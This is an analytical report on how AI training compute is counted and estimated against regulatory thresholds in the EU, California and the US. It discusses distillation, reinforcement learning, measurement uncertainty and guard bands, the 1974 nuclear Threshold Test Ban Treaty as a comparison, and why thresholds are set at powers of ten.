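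A narrow rule could also leave out part of reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every attempt, and more if the developer discards most attempts. Erben and colleagues give an extreme example in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because the moves depended on the system's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model.

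The scoring often comes from a reward model, a separate network that a developer trains to judge answers. Epoch AI describes this as computationally intensive, since a developer may generate millions of answers for it, but gives no figure. The European Commission exempts the training of reward models and of value functions, which predict how well an attempt will turn out. Erben and colleagues also exclude the training of a helper model if it is frozen, and count only the compute for running it. If two models improve each other during training, Erben and colleagues count the training of both. Many value functions learn alongside the main model, so this rule would seem to include them, although the Commission explicitly exempts them.

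Other post-training stages usually take much less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% of its pre-training compute. For a related model, Tülu 405B, they calculate that training on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute. This stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

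Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risk, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so as not to discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it is hard to separate from training that adds capabilities. If safety training uses as little compute as these two examples, exempting it hardly changes the total.

### Teacher models

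Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it, and train the student. Training the teacher can take by far the most. According to Epoch AI, training DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance. Counting BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total more than thirty times larger.

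The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. It has no specific rule for running the teacher, but its general principle probably covers this, since the teacher's output contributes to the student's capabilities. It is less clear whether running the teacher counts for models below the systemic-risk threshold, such as Model H, because the student's updates depend on the teacher's output but the teacher's own operations don't update anything. Erben and colleagues would count running the teacher for any model, as long as its output is specific to the training run.

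A good reason to exclude the teacher's training compute is that one teacher can serve many students, and including it would count the same operations in every student's total. The developer of a weak student that was cheap to train would also have the same duties as the developer of its very large teacher. If the teacher is also on the market, the regulator can assess it directly.

Casper and colleagues answer that a student's capabilities depend heavily on its teacher, so a count that omits the teacher is a poor guide to what the student can do. They cite DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for the model, but did not include the costs of R1, a stronger reasoning model whose output it used in part of V3's post-training.

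The example shows how a narrow count can make a model's training compute look small, but the choice of count would not have changed DeepSeek-V3's status under EU law. The released version of R1 was built on V3's pre-trained network, so adding the full compute of both models would count V3's pre-training twice. If the extra reinforcement learning took a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, as it did for R1-Zero, the two models together took a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's upper threshold.

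### Recomputation and discarded versions

During the forward pass, a network produces intermediate results called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token, so recalculating all the activations adds a third to the total, and recalculating only some adds less.

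The Frontier Model Forum leaves out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable, and the Commission exempts it too. If two developers trained identical models on identical data, and only one had to recompute because it was short of memory, it would be odd for only that developer to cross a threshold. Casper and colleagues would count recomputation because the chips perform the operations. For the same reason, they count multiplications by zero, which occur when developers switch off parts of a network during training, but Erben and colleagues leave out operations on parameters that are zero.

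Deciding whether to count discarded versions is harder. Before and during a large project, developers train many models that they never release. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them, and Erben and colleagues regard them as contributions to the field in general. Casper and colleagues, however, point out that a developer may train several models with different settings and keep the best one.

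The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons people learned, such as research into better training methods. This exemption covers most experiments. But when a developer keeps the best ten of 100 samples, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, and choosing the best of several finished models looks more like that than like research. If a developer trained three full-sized versions of a model and kept one, counting all three could triple its total.

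### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips work faster in formats with fewer bits, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach a threshold in about half the time. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission count every operation equally, regardless of precision. The Forum argues that the number of operations is the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues agree, noting that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers at the same FLOP.

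Erben and colleagues are less consistent about models whose parameters take up a single bit each, which replace most multiplications with simpler operations. They recommend counting the operations that the chips actually perform, and suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could then fall to as little as 0.16. That would turn 10^25 FLOP into about 2.7 × 10^23. But they get 0.16 from the energy that the operations use, which is about 38 times lower, rather than from the number of operations. If the chips skipped every multiplication but still did every addition, the count would only halve.

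### Combined models

Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Its training compute could be counted as 10^25 FLOP, the largest of the ten figures, or as 10^26, their sum. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest figure by default, plus any training after the combination, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but they see no evidence that this would become common, and they suggest switching to the sum if it does.

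The European Commission requires developers to include the compute behind any weights they merge or build on, which gives a total of 10^26 for the ten models. The Frontier Model Forum gets the same total if the developer trains the combined model further as a single system. If the models only work side by side, the Forum counts each one separately.

Erben and colleagues use a different rule when a developer averages the parameters of several models. They count any shared starting point once and then add the compute unique to each model. If the ten models all started from one base that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each then received 10^24 FLOP of its own training, the total is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The same ten models can therefore count as 10^25 or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how the developer combines them. Adding up their ten individual totals gives 10^26 FLOP, because that counts the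 base ten times.

### A worked example

The following model is invented, but most of its proportions are similar to those of real models. Its developer pre-trained it with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then used reinforcement learning in the same proportion as R1-Zero. The developer also generated private synthetic data, recalculated all activations during pre-training, and used a teacher model it had trained itself. Running the teacher took negligible compute because it processed so little data.

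| Item | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| Full recomputation | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.48 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.48 × 10^25 |

The highest total is more than three times the lowest, although every entry is exact. The model's total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rules and 1.08 × 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' rules if recomputation is left out. The Frontier Model Forum's rules don't address synthetic data, so they could give either figure, depending on how they are read. Casper and colleagues would count all 3.48 × 10^25, or 1.48 × 10^25 if the teacher were another developer's open model.

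All these totals are above 10^25, so the choice of rules doesn't affect this model's legal status. If every item were 10% smaller, the choice would matter, because the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules but 9.7 × 10^24 under those of Erben and colleagues.

Erben and colleagues also propose a shortcut that could change the result for the original model. Developers would not have to track techniques in detail if those techniques together used less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked them to. Reinforcement learning accounts for 17% of the model's 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The study does not make entirely clear whether an untracked technique is also left out of the total. If it is, the model's total falls to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

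### Why better measurement doesn't settle the matter

Averaging several independent estimates can often reduce measurement error, because some will be too high and others too low, but it doesn't resolve differences in counting rules. Ten analysts who apply the Commission's rules to the invented model will get totals around 1.2 × 10^25, and ten who apply the rules of Casper and colleagues will get totals around 3.5 × 10^25. The average of all twenty, about 2.3 × 10^25, isn't correct under either set of rules.

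One of Erben and colleagues' own proposals has this problem. They want developers to make both an architecture estimate and a hardware estimate and to report the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Across 23 estimates for each method, they found an average difference of about a factor of 1.4. But they also note that hardware estimates usually include all the computation the chips did. For the invented model, a meter on the developer's chips would record 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP without the teacher, while the architecture method would give 1.08 × 10^25 for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These totals also differ by a factor of about 1.4, with no measurement error. Some of the difference Erben and colleagues found may also come from counting different things.

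If the EU, California and the developers all used the same standard list of what to count, they would get the same total from the same records. That would remove most of the disagreement, even without better measurement tools. Some cases would remain unclear, since developers keep inventing techniques that no list mentions. Changing the list can also disrupt developers' plans. Erben and colleagues describe a developer that plans a release around a technique that doesn't count, and a regulator that adds the technique to the list after training has begun.

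Counting rules also differ from measurement error in that developers can exploit them, by moving work from activities that count to activities that don't. Casper and colleagues expect companies to do this whenever a lower total brings lighter duties. Under the Commission's rules, a developer could train a large teacher model, keep it private and release only the student. It could also publish its synthetic data before training on it. In the smaller version of the invented model, publishing the data would lower the total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, without changing the computation.

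Publishing the data would also give it to competitors, so few developers may think it worthwhile. Casper and colleagues propose to close this kind of loophole by counting anything the same developer released openly within, for example, six months before development began. They would also require itemised reports that regulators can audit, and set separate thresholds for compute and cost, with the rules applying if either is crossed. A developer that replaced machine-generated data with human writing to save compute would then come closer to the cost threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 required new models to cross both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could have avoided the rules by staying below either one.

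Counting everything also has drawbacks. Requiring developers to add up the compute of every model they merge gives them a reason to avoid merging even where it is useful, and Erben and colleagues warn that a merged model's capabilities grow much less than its compute total. They prefer to accept some omissions and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That check might expose a student model with a very large teacher, but it could also flag a developer that had found a more efficient way to train.

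## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Suppose a regulator and a developer agree on which operations count, but the developer estimates that training a model took fewer than 10^25 of them and the regulator estimates that it took more (see "How training operations are estimated and how far the estimates differ" for why estimates can differ like this). The outcome depends on how large the errors are likely to be and on who has to prove what. If they also disagree about which operations count, better estimates won't settle the matter (see "How the choice of what to count changes the total").

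### How often an estimate falls on the wrong side

If the logarithm of an estimate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the logarithm of the true count, then 90% of estimates have logarithms within 1.645 standard deviations of that centre. The standard deviation measures how wide the curve is.

Factor-of-three uncertainty corresponds to Epoch AI's "confident" band. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so:

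standard deviation = 0.477 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.29 orders of magnitude

A model that actually took 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 0.301 orders of magnitude above the line, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.301. That is 1.04 standard deviations, so a normally distributed estimate centred on the true count falls below the line about 15% of the time. The table gives this probability for other true counts and levels of uncertainty.

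| Uncertainty of the estimate (90% interval) | True count 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 28% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Factor of 2 | 41% | 17% | 5% | under 1% |
| Factor of 3 | 44% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Factor of 10 | 47% | 39% | 31% | 22% |

No realistic estimate is reliable very close to the 10^25 FLOP line. At 1.1 × 10^25, an estimate good to a factor of 1.3 is still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and less precise estimates are only slightly better than a coin toss. At 2 × 10^25, a developer with good records will almost never be wrong, but an outsider with factor-of-three uncertainty will be wrong about one time in seven. The errors are symmetrical, so a model that used half of 10^25 FLOP has the same 15% chance of appearing above the line to that outsider.

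These percentages start from the true count, which the regulator doesn't know. It has only an estimate, and the chance that the model is above the line also depends on how common models of each size are. Suppose, for illustration, that models become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in compute. Many models that appear to be near 10^25 would then be smaller ones that an analyst has overestimated. With factor-of-three uncertainty, only about 25% of the models estimated at exactly 10^25 would truly be above it. At an estimate of 2 × 10^25, about 64% would be.

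The bell curve probably also makes large mistakes look too rare. With a standard deviation of 0.29, an estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten or more only about once in 1,800 cases. Yet the two methods differ by that much for Model H, one of only eight models in the European Commission's annex. The table's probabilities are therefore safer to use for small errors than for large ones.

### The Commission's 30% margin

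The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The guidelines allow this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, particularly before training has finished. If a developer reports E, the true count should be between 0.7 × E and 1.3 × E. The top of that range reaches 10^25 when E is about 7.7 × 10^24, and the bottom reaches it when E is about 1.43 × 10^25. Any report between those two figures is compatible with a true count on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

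If a developer estimates before the main training run that its model will use 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is below the threshold and the developer doesn't automatically have to notify the Commission. It must still document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and keep tracking compute for the whole life of the model. The Commission treats any later training by the same developer as part of the same model. Another 8 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, about 9% of the original estimate, would bring the total to the threshold.

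The developer may have to notify the Commission even without further training. The Commission says notification may be due before training is complete if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the 30% margin is a 90% interval, a model estimated at 9.2 × 10^24 has nearly a one-in-three chance of ending up above 10^25. The Commission does not specify in its guidelines whether one in three is "reasonably likely", or whether the margin is a 90% interval. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues asked for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty". They also suggested that developers submit their shortest and longest planned training times, which would show a regulator whether the model would exceed the threshold at the upper end of the plan.

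A developer that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 must notify the Commission, even though the true count could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24. It can't subtract the margin of error before comparing its estimate with the threshold. If it contests the model's classification, the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a small excess should help the developer's case.

The rules on estimation and notification don't cover conflicts between two estimates. Suppose the developer reports 9.2 × 10^24 and the Commission, working from the same records, gets 1.1 × 10^25. Each figure is within 30% of the other. If the Commission is right, the developer's duties began when the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the developer for failing to notify. A careful, documented estimate would presumably count in the developer's favour, but the guidelines contain no guarantee that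 it would prevent a fine.

These rules also don't specify who has to prove the count. The European Commission places the burden of proof on developers only for the later question of whether a model above 10^25 is among the most advanced.

### The 5% tolerance and the proposal for two estimates

The Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance is much lower than the Commission's 30%, but it covers fewer kinds of error. It applies to the combined effect of shortcuts in the calculation, such as ignoring the embedding table, the normalisation steps or the small network that assigns tokens to experts. The Forum sets no limit on errors in the inputs, such as a wrong utilisation figure. A developer could therefore stay within the tolerance and still have a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

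The Forum also suggests putting more work into an estimate when the result is close to a threshold. A developer can begin by multiplying chip-days by peak speed. This gives an upper limit, so a more detailed calculation is needed only if the result is not below the threshold. The method works less well when the number format is unclear. For DeepSeek-V3, the upper limit is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak speed, which is below a threshold of 10^25, but 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at their 8-bit peak, which is above it.

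The proposal by Erben and colleagues to require both an architecture estimate and a hardware estimate needs a rule for combining them. The annex to their study specifies the harmonic mean as the final figure, rather than the geometric mean, and near the line this choice can decide the case. If the architecture method gives 8.0 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10^25, the results are:

| Way of averaging | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
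|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Geometric mean | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

They describe the harmonic mean as more robust, but it is always the lowest of the three means when the estimates differ, so it favours the developer in close cases.

Reporting both estimates is also meant to catch false reports. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which makes it harder to attribute a gap to fraud. The test is therefore too coarse to settle a dispute between 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25.

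A dishonest developer can also easily pass a check that compares estimates from token count and chip-hours. If the true count is 3 × 10^25 operations and the developer divides both reported figures by four, both methods will give about 7.5 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraudulent reports, because the developer supplies the inputs for both estimates. A regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training or ask cloud companies for their records. Those records would mostly give an upper limit on the size of the run. Around 75% of data centres are also outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments' cooperation or would have to apply its law abroad.

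### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

Factory inspectors face the same problem when a part measures almost exactly the maximum permitted size. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, separates the limit the part must meet from the limit the inspector applies to the measurement. The gap between the two is called a guard band. An inspector who wants to avoid passing bad parts sets the measurement limit below the maximum permitted size, while one who wants to avoid rejecting good parts sets it above.

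Police can apply the second approach to a speed camera's readings. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 95% sure that a driver was speeding should wait for a reading of about 103 km/h. The guard band is only about 3 km/h because the camera is accurate.

With factor-of-three uncertainty, a model exactly at 10^25 has a 5% chance of being estimated above 3 × 10^25, because the 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. A regulator that wants to be 95% confident before it accuses a developer must therefore wait for an estimate of 3 × 10^25. A regulator that wants to miss as few large models as possible would instead treat every model estimated above 3.3 × 10^24 as covered. The table shows how often each rule would cover a model, depending on its true count.

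| Decision rule | True count 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover any model estimated above 3.3 × 10^24 | 73% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Cover any model estimated above 10^25 | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% | over 99% |
| Accuse only if the estimate is above 3 × 10^25 | under 1% | 5% | 27% | 50% | 95% |

Under the rule with the low limit, developers bear the risk of measurement error, and most models at half the threshold get duties that the law did not intend for them. Without a guard band, developers and the public share that risk equally. Under the accuser's rule, the public bears it. A developer could then train a model with twice the permitted compute and have a 73% chance of avoiding an accusation. The regulator would be 95% sure of catching a violation only if the true count were at least 9 × 10^25, nine times the written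 limit.

The enforceable limit therefore depends on how accurate the compute estimate is. To show that a model has crossed the European threshold of 10^25, an investigator needs an estimate of at least 2 × 10^25 if the uncertainty is a factor of two, or 10^26 if it is a factor of ten. In the second case, the investigator could enforce the European threshold no more strictly than the American one, which is 10^26. Lawmakers could compensate by setting a lower threshold, but the law would then cover more models, as discussed in "How precisely a threshold can be defended".

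The 95% in this rule means that a regulator would accuse a developer whose model is exactly at the line at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that an accused developer's model is above the line. If models become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier illustration, about 84% of those estimated at exactly 3 × 10^25 would be above the line.

A regulator can use different guard bands for different decisions, because a mistaken fine or ban harms a developer much more than a mistaken request for documents, which takes up some staff time. The Commission could apply a low limit to outside estimates when deciding which developers to ask for documents, then judge each case on the developer's records, where the uncertainty is closer to 30% than to a factor of three. This is harder under a treaty that prohibits training above a certain level, because a state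 that suspects a violation may have no right to see the records.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The closest historical case is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to a yield of 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side had to judge from a distance whether the other's explosions were below the limit. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes how they did this and why it led to a dispute.

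An underground explosion sends out seismic waves. Analysts measured the size of a particular wave on a seismograph, corrected for distance and local conditions, and converted the result into a yield. The conversion formula came from American and French tests with known yields and was calibrated for the American test site in Nevada. The rock deep below Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield, and analysts had to subtract a correction of uncertain size.

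American officials usually described the resulting uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning an interval that should contain the true yield 95 times out of 100. An explosion estimated at 150 kilotons could thus have been anywhere from 75 to 300. On the 90% definition used here for compute, the uncertainty was a factor of about 1.8, and an accuser who wanted 95% confidence that a test had exceeded 150 kilotons would have had to wait for an estimate of about 270.

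In March 1987 the Reagan administration, without that level of confidence, reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about ten of the more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. But if a country tested only at exactly 150 kilotons, measurement error alone would put about half of the estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, roughly the same number appeared to be violations. All the estimates for both countries were within the range the agency would expect from yields of 150 kilotons or less. Statistical studies of the whole series, including an early one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing the limit.

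A Defense Department official told two Senate committees in early 1987 that a nuclear test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below, and two such explosions had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both being estimated that low. A Livermore expert told the Senate that a country testing at 300 kilotons also risked an estimate of 450 or 500. Random error gave the country no useful opportunity to cheat, because it could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Only a systematic error could help it, for example if the Americans subtracted too much for the difference in rock and the Soviet side knew this.

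The obvious way for both governments to reduce the systematic error was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. The treaty's protocol provided for two such explosions in each distinct testing area, along with an exchange of geological data, but only after ratification. The Senate had declined to approve ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so concern about the uncertainty held up the exchange that might have reduced it. Many experts doubted the value of the exchange anyway, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other declared.

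The administration instead proposed an on-site system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion was. The uncertainty was reportedly a factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons, but the system required foreign staff and equipment at the site for every test. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that seismic methods could do about as well after calibration, and that one or two CORRTEX measurements could provide that calibration. Most seismologists already believed that newer methods would reduce the uncertainty of seismic estimates from a factor of two to about 1.5.

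The standard of proof had also changed. In 1974, American officials considered an uncertainty of a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. They defined it with a 90% interval, so their standard was looser than the factor of two that their successors found inadequate. The agency suggested that the standard had changed depending on how attractive particular monitoring systems were.

The dispute ended with direct measurement. The Soviet Union proposed calibrating both countries' sites in July 1987, and in August and September 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site. By October, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, agreement on new protocols appeared possible before Reagan left office. The two governments did not sign the protocols until June 1990. These provided for on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into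 force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

### Where the comparison fails

The statistical studies that cleared the Soviet Union relied on a long series of tests. One estimate above 150 kilotons proved little, but 200 estimates together showed the probable upper limit of the true yields. A developer may train only one or two models a year near a given threshold, using different methods and chips each time, so a regulator has no comparable series to study and must judge each case mostly in isolation.

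Random error also protects a compute threshold less well than it protected the treaty. The Soviet Union did not know how a given explosion would register on American instruments, but an AI developer knows its own figures and can often guess what an outsider will assume. If analysts assume 40% utilisation and the developer achieves 55%, their hardware estimate will be too low by a factor of about 1.4 every time. A true count of 1.3 × 10^25 would then look like 9.5 × 10^24. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this kind of systematic error exploitable, and the developer can hide it by not publishing its utilisation.

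The two limits also work differently in law. An explosion above 150 kilotons would have breached the treaty, whereas training a model above 10^25 FLOP is legal in the EU as long as the developer notifies the Commission and carries out the duties that follow. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, so a mistaken estimate need not decide whether the model is covered. The treaty had no equivalent power. It is a much closer comparison for the proposed bans on training above a fixed level, because the compute count alone would determine whether a state had broken the agreement.

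Regulators also lack an equivalent of CORRTEX. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), compute rules in the EU and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures, and neither has an independent technical way to check them. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but chip makers designed these to find faults, and a developer can access them through the chip's own control software. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become sufficiently widespread.

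Remote monitoring is also less informative. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so do weather simulations and other scientific computing, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Regulators could start to fill that gap as the nuclear powers eventually did, by calibrating their methods on known cases. They could ask analysts to estimate the compute of models whose developers have opened their records, without showing the analysts the true figures, and use the errors to set the guard band.

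## Why the numbers are powers of ten

Drafters nearly always set compute thresholds at powers of ten. Four explanations seem plausible, and more than one may apply to the same threshold. Experts usually discuss compute in orders of magnitude, so drafters may choose powers of ten out of habit. They may be unsure where serious risk begins and prefer a number that looks approximate. They may want a threshold close to the compute used to train the largest existing models and choose the nearest power of ten. Or they may copy the number from an earlier law.

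Ordinary rounding would produce powers of ten much less often. If drafters calculated thresholds that were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and rounded each to one significant digit, only results between 0.95 and 1.5 times a power of ten would round to that power. This range covers log(1.5 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.20 of each order of magnitude, so about 20% of the thresholds would be powers of ten. The rest would be figures such as 2 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^24.

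This baseline can't serve as a significance test, because drafters know about each other's thresholds. If the drafters of the four American and Korean rules that use 10^26 had each made their own calculation, all four would have landed on powers of ten about once in 625 cases. If three of them copied the fourth, there was only one calculation, and the chance of it landing on a power of ten was one in five.

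### How the EU arrived at 10^23

The EU's lower threshold is the only one for which officials have published both the calculation and an earlier draft. They started from the preamble to the AI Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general-purpose. The Act doesn't define a large amount. The AI Office replaced both conditions with a single compute figure, based on how much compute developers had used for models of about that size.

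The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, lists four such models and proposes a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission used eight models for the final version in July and set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP. Two of the original four appear to be among the eight.

| Reference model | Draft estimate (FLOP) | Final estimate (FLOP) |
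|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 | Removed |
| Language model, 1.1 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | Removed |
| Language model, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Image model, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Six more language models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Not included | 1.3 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Geometric mean | 2.7 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
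| Threshold | 10^22 | 10^23 |

In the draft, the AI Office wrote that developers typically train these models with "approximately" 10^22 FLOP, although its highest estimate was forty times its lowest. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 2.7 × 10^22, which is just below the halfway point between 10^22 and 10^23 on a logarithmic scale (3.2 × 10^22) and so rounds to 10^22. The arithmetic mean (5.5 × 10^22) and the median (4.8 × 10^22) are above the halfway point and round to 10^23. The AI Office could therefore have used the same four models to justify a threshold ten times higher, and it did not explain which average it used, if any.

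The Commission then removed the two smallest models because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. That alone would almost have justified the change, because the geometric mean of the two remaining draft estimates is 9.5 × 10^22. The six new models raised the mean further. The image model's estimate fell slightly, although its chip-hours stayed the same, because officials now assumed 50% utilisation instead of 56%.

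The revision greatly changed what "a large amount of data" means. For a model with exactly a billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 to 17 trillion, according to the short formula (6 × parameters × tokens).

Officials rounded down to a power of ten both times. Rounding to one digit would have given 3 × 10^22 in the draft and 2 × 10^23 in the final version. Of the eight models the Commission studied, six are clearly above 10^23 and the image model is almost exactly on it, but only two are above 2 × 10^23. A threshold at the higher level would have excluded most of the models it was supposed to describe. The coarser rounding may also be more accurate. If Model H took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the architecture method's estimate, the geometric mean falls to 1.3 × 10^23, which rounds to 10^23 even at one digit.

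In this case, officials started with estimates and placed the threshold among them, so neither copying nor a gap above existing models is needed to explain their choice. They had enough information to choose a figure such as 2 × 10^23 but kept to powers of ten, which suggests either habit or doubt about the estimates. They called the result "approximate" and expected to revise it, but didn't say why they rounded it so much.

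### The habit of counting in orders of magnitude

Experts who advise on compute thresholds often group models by order of magnitude of training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) placed models "below the frontier" between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, those "at the frontier" between 10^25 and 10^26, and those above it between 10^26 and 10^27. They also suggested that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" in case developers find better ways to improve models after pre-training.

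*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this scheme but gives only the lower end of each range, so "at the frontier" becomes 10^25. A reader who wants a threshold for frontier models would naturally use that number, though the original range extends to 10^26.

Charts of training compute encourage the same habit. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, showed the thresholds of President Biden's executive order on a logarithmic chart of notable models, and Heim and Koessler added the EU's. Such charts usually have a gridline at each power of ten. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a new model on that trend would pass a gridline about every 20 months. Powers of ten therefore roughly mark successive generations of models.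 These charts date from 2024, after the executive order and the political agreement on the AI Act, so they show how experts present thresholds but are only indirect evidence of how the drafters chose them.

Powers of ten also appear in thresholds for quantities that people rarely plot on logarithmic scales. According to Ansari, the executive order covered computing clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and network connections above 100 gigabits per second. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, used $100 million and $10 million for its two cost tests.

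EU lawmakers have used less round numbers when they had a reference point. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Nobody has an equivalent reference point for the compute at which an AI model becomes dangerous.

### Uncertainty about where the risk begins

People tend to understand round numbers as approximate. The linguist Manfred Krifka explains this in *Approximate Interpretation of Number Words* (2007) by the scales speakers have in mind. A speaker who says that a town is 100 kilometres away could be using a fine scale that marks every kilometre or a coarse one that marks only the tens. The listener will usually assume the coarse scale, because "100" covers many more possible distances on it. The number 97 is marked only on the fine scale, so the listener takes "97 kilometres"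 as exact.

A court or regulator can't treat 10^25 as "somewhere around 10^25", although this reasoning would lead a reader to understand it that way. The AI Act's presumption covers any model above 10^25 FLOP, however small the excess, and a developer has to report its compute to two significant figures. Drafters who use a power of ten because they are unsure still produce a rule as exact as one set at 1.3 × 10^25.

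Several drafters have admitted they were unsure. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in September 2024, reported that the people behind the American and European rules considered them an imperfect starting point. The 10^26 threshold was temporary under the executive order, which required the Secretary of Commerce to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, also treated the threshold as temporary. The AI Office warned in its consultation that its own compute threshold was likely to change.

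ABC News quoted the computer scientist Sara Hooker as saying there is "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10^26 an arbitrary threshold.

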